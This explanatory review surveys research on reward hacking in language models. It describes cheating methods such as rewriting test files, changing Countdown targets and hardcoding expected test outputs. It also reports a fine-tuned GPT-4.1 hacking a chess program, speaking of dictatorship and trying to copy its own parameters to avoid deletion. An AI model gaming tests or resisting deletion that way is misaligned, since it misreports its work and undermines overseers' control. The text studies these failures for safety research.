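A few examples can have this effect because they make the exploit common enough for the search to find. Each training step used 256 answers, so a model that imitated the data perfectly would cheat about three times in the first step. A further experiment used 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. Three small models all began cheating later at 5% than at the higher shares, and two of them also had a lower final rate of cheating.

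How a model cheated also seemed to depend on how it had learned to cheat. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen o4-mini's cheats, almost always rewrote the test, a method it had apparently picked up from them. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target. Asked to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, it calculated $96 + 83 + 6 - 10 = 175$ and set the target to 175. But the two models also differ in size, so the comparison doesn't prove that the demonstrations determined the method.

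After training, the models also cheated on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions that passed the visible tests, an automated judge classed 3% as cheats before training and 38% after both stages. The models cheated by writing the expected answers to the visible tests into their programs, so they had learned something more general than rewriting a test file.

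Some models pick up cheating from examples more easily than others. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found that Qwen 3 models were very slow to learn to cheat through reinforcement learning unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. The researchers then fine-tuned models on 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 others. Without a request to cheat, GPT-OSS 20B used the new exploits about 25% of the time and Qwen 3 32B less than 5%. When the prompt asked for exploits, both succeeded about 35% of the time, so they differed more in their tendency to cheat than in their ability to do it.

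Deleting bad examples from the training data doesn't remove an ability the model already has. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), a model fine-tuned on data with every cheat removed still cheated on roughly 30% of tasks when the prompt encouraged it, the same as before training. Better filtering can still repair some of the damage caused by learning to cheat. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) stopped reinforcement learning before cheating took over, sampled answers from the model, discarded those that looked like cheats, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. This recovered much of its real ability.

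### Does a student that imitates cheating exploit anything?

In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 1,073 short conversations. In each, a user sets a task and says how they will judge the answer, for example by whether an email includes polite phrases. The assistant then writes a poor answer that does well by that measure. The researchers removed conversations with harmful or dishonest answers, so the examples showed only harmless cheating.

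After this training, the models cheated on new kinds of task and preferred graders who would overlook bad work. GPT-4.1 tried to hack a chess program in 94% of games, although its success rate when told to hack fell from 27% to 8%. It also sometimes talked of setting up a dictatorship, or tried to copy its own parameters to avoid deletion. Training only on the programming examples did not cause this wider misbehaviour. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* found a similar spread from minor to serious cheating. Successful cheating on tasks where it would do serious harm rose from 28% to 78%, though the training and test tasks had a similar structure.

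The students in these experiments did not exploit a training signal during fine-tuning, because they were trained to match examples and no score depended on what they produced. A perfect imitator of o4-mini's filtered solutions would cheat 1.2% of the time, and more solutions from the same source would contain the same share of cheats. The filtered solutions are therefore a wrong target, much like pretraining documents that describe AI systems as cheats.

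The Countdown-Code filter didn't remove the cheats from the training data, but it barely increased their share, because it rejected only about 400 of 16,000 solutions. Exploitation began in the next stage, when the student produced cheats of its own and the proxy reward reinforced them. An inherited exploit can therefore start as a flaw in the target and become exploitation later. In a loop that repeats, however, exploitation would begin earlier, when the filter accepts cheats because the test overrates them.

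The wrong-target explanation covers less of what Taylor and colleagues found. It explains the cheating on similar tasks, but not the responses about shutdown and dictatorships, because the 1,073 conversations contained nothing about either. A model could match those conversations perfectly and still respond to a shutdown in any number of ways. Its response depends on how it generalizes, as with shortcuts that fit the data no better than the intended rule.

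### Honest answers that taught cheating

The experiment by ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, is harder to classify. GPT-4o-mini received programming problems along with test cases, one of which was wrong. It could pass every test only by adding a special case for the wrong one, which counted as cheating. The researchers made their training data in three steps:

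1. They generated solutions with an instruction to pass the tests even if this required special cases. GPT-4o-mini cheated 28% of the time.
2. They drew ten solutions per problem, used a language model to identify cheats, and kept only honest solutions.
3. They deleted the instruction and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the remaining prompts and solutions.

After fine-tuning, the model cheated significantly more often on new problems from the same collection. When the researchers left the instruction in the training prompts, training on honest solutions reduced cheating. When they deleted it, training produced nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on only cheating solutions.

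That last comparison is less striking than it sounds because, as a commenter pointed out, the ordinary training kept the instruction in the prompt, so the model could learn to cheat only when told to. Khalifa and colleagues saw this happen on Countdown-Code, where models trained with an instruction to exploit the test did so nearly 100% of the time, but almost stopped when the instruction was removed.

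The rise probably came from the reasoning that preceded each solution. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the reasoning traces, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and identified a test as wrong in 20%. In one trace, it noticed that a test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0, considered adding a special case, and then wrote a correct program. With the instruction deleted, such examples teach a model to think about passing tests without being asked.

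Some readers doubted that the data were clean, and one argued that the language model used as a judge could have missed some cheats. The researchers replied that there were only 146 examples, that they had read many of them, and that they had searched the reasoning for words such as "incorrect" and "test". They had found and removed two or three cheats that the judge missed. They had also first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, where recognizing a cheat needs no judge. The Countdown-Code results support their reply. Models fine-tuned on data with 1.2% cheats almost never cheated until reinforcement learning began, so one or two overlooked cheats would be unlikely to have much effect.

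The model's outputs might also have carried hidden traces of its inclination to cheat, which only the same model would pick up. To test this, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions. GPT-4o cheated more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often to begin with, cheated less. But for every model, deleting the instruction led to more cheating than leaving it in, so hidden traces can't be the whole explanation.

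The failure in this experiment does not clearly fit either category, a wrong target or an exploited score. Every example ended with an honest program, so a learner that matched the examples perfectly would never cheat on problems from the same collection. The filter selected against cheating, so no error in a score favoured it.

The strongest reason to call the target wrong is that the model trained on the reasoning as well as the programs, and nobody wanted it to dwell on the tests. That is a flaw in the target, but a model that learned the target perfectly would copy the honest endings too. GPT-4o-mini evidently learned the reasoning without reliably learning to end it honestly. One commenter suggested that fine-tuning changes a model's style of reasoning more easily than its final answers, and that the answers then follow from the reasoning. This would also explain why the models that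 already cheated often improved.

The failure is therefore closer to overfitting, and to cases where a learner prefers a shortcut over a better rule, because it comes from how a real model learns from limited data. The outcome labels were already correct, so correcting them can't fix it. Removing the suspicious reasoning or training on the programs alone, which several readers proposed, might fix it. The researchers say that deleted instructions are almost certainly not why today's commercial models cheat, but they worry that other kinds of training could also make models reason more about cheating, even when the final score is accurate.
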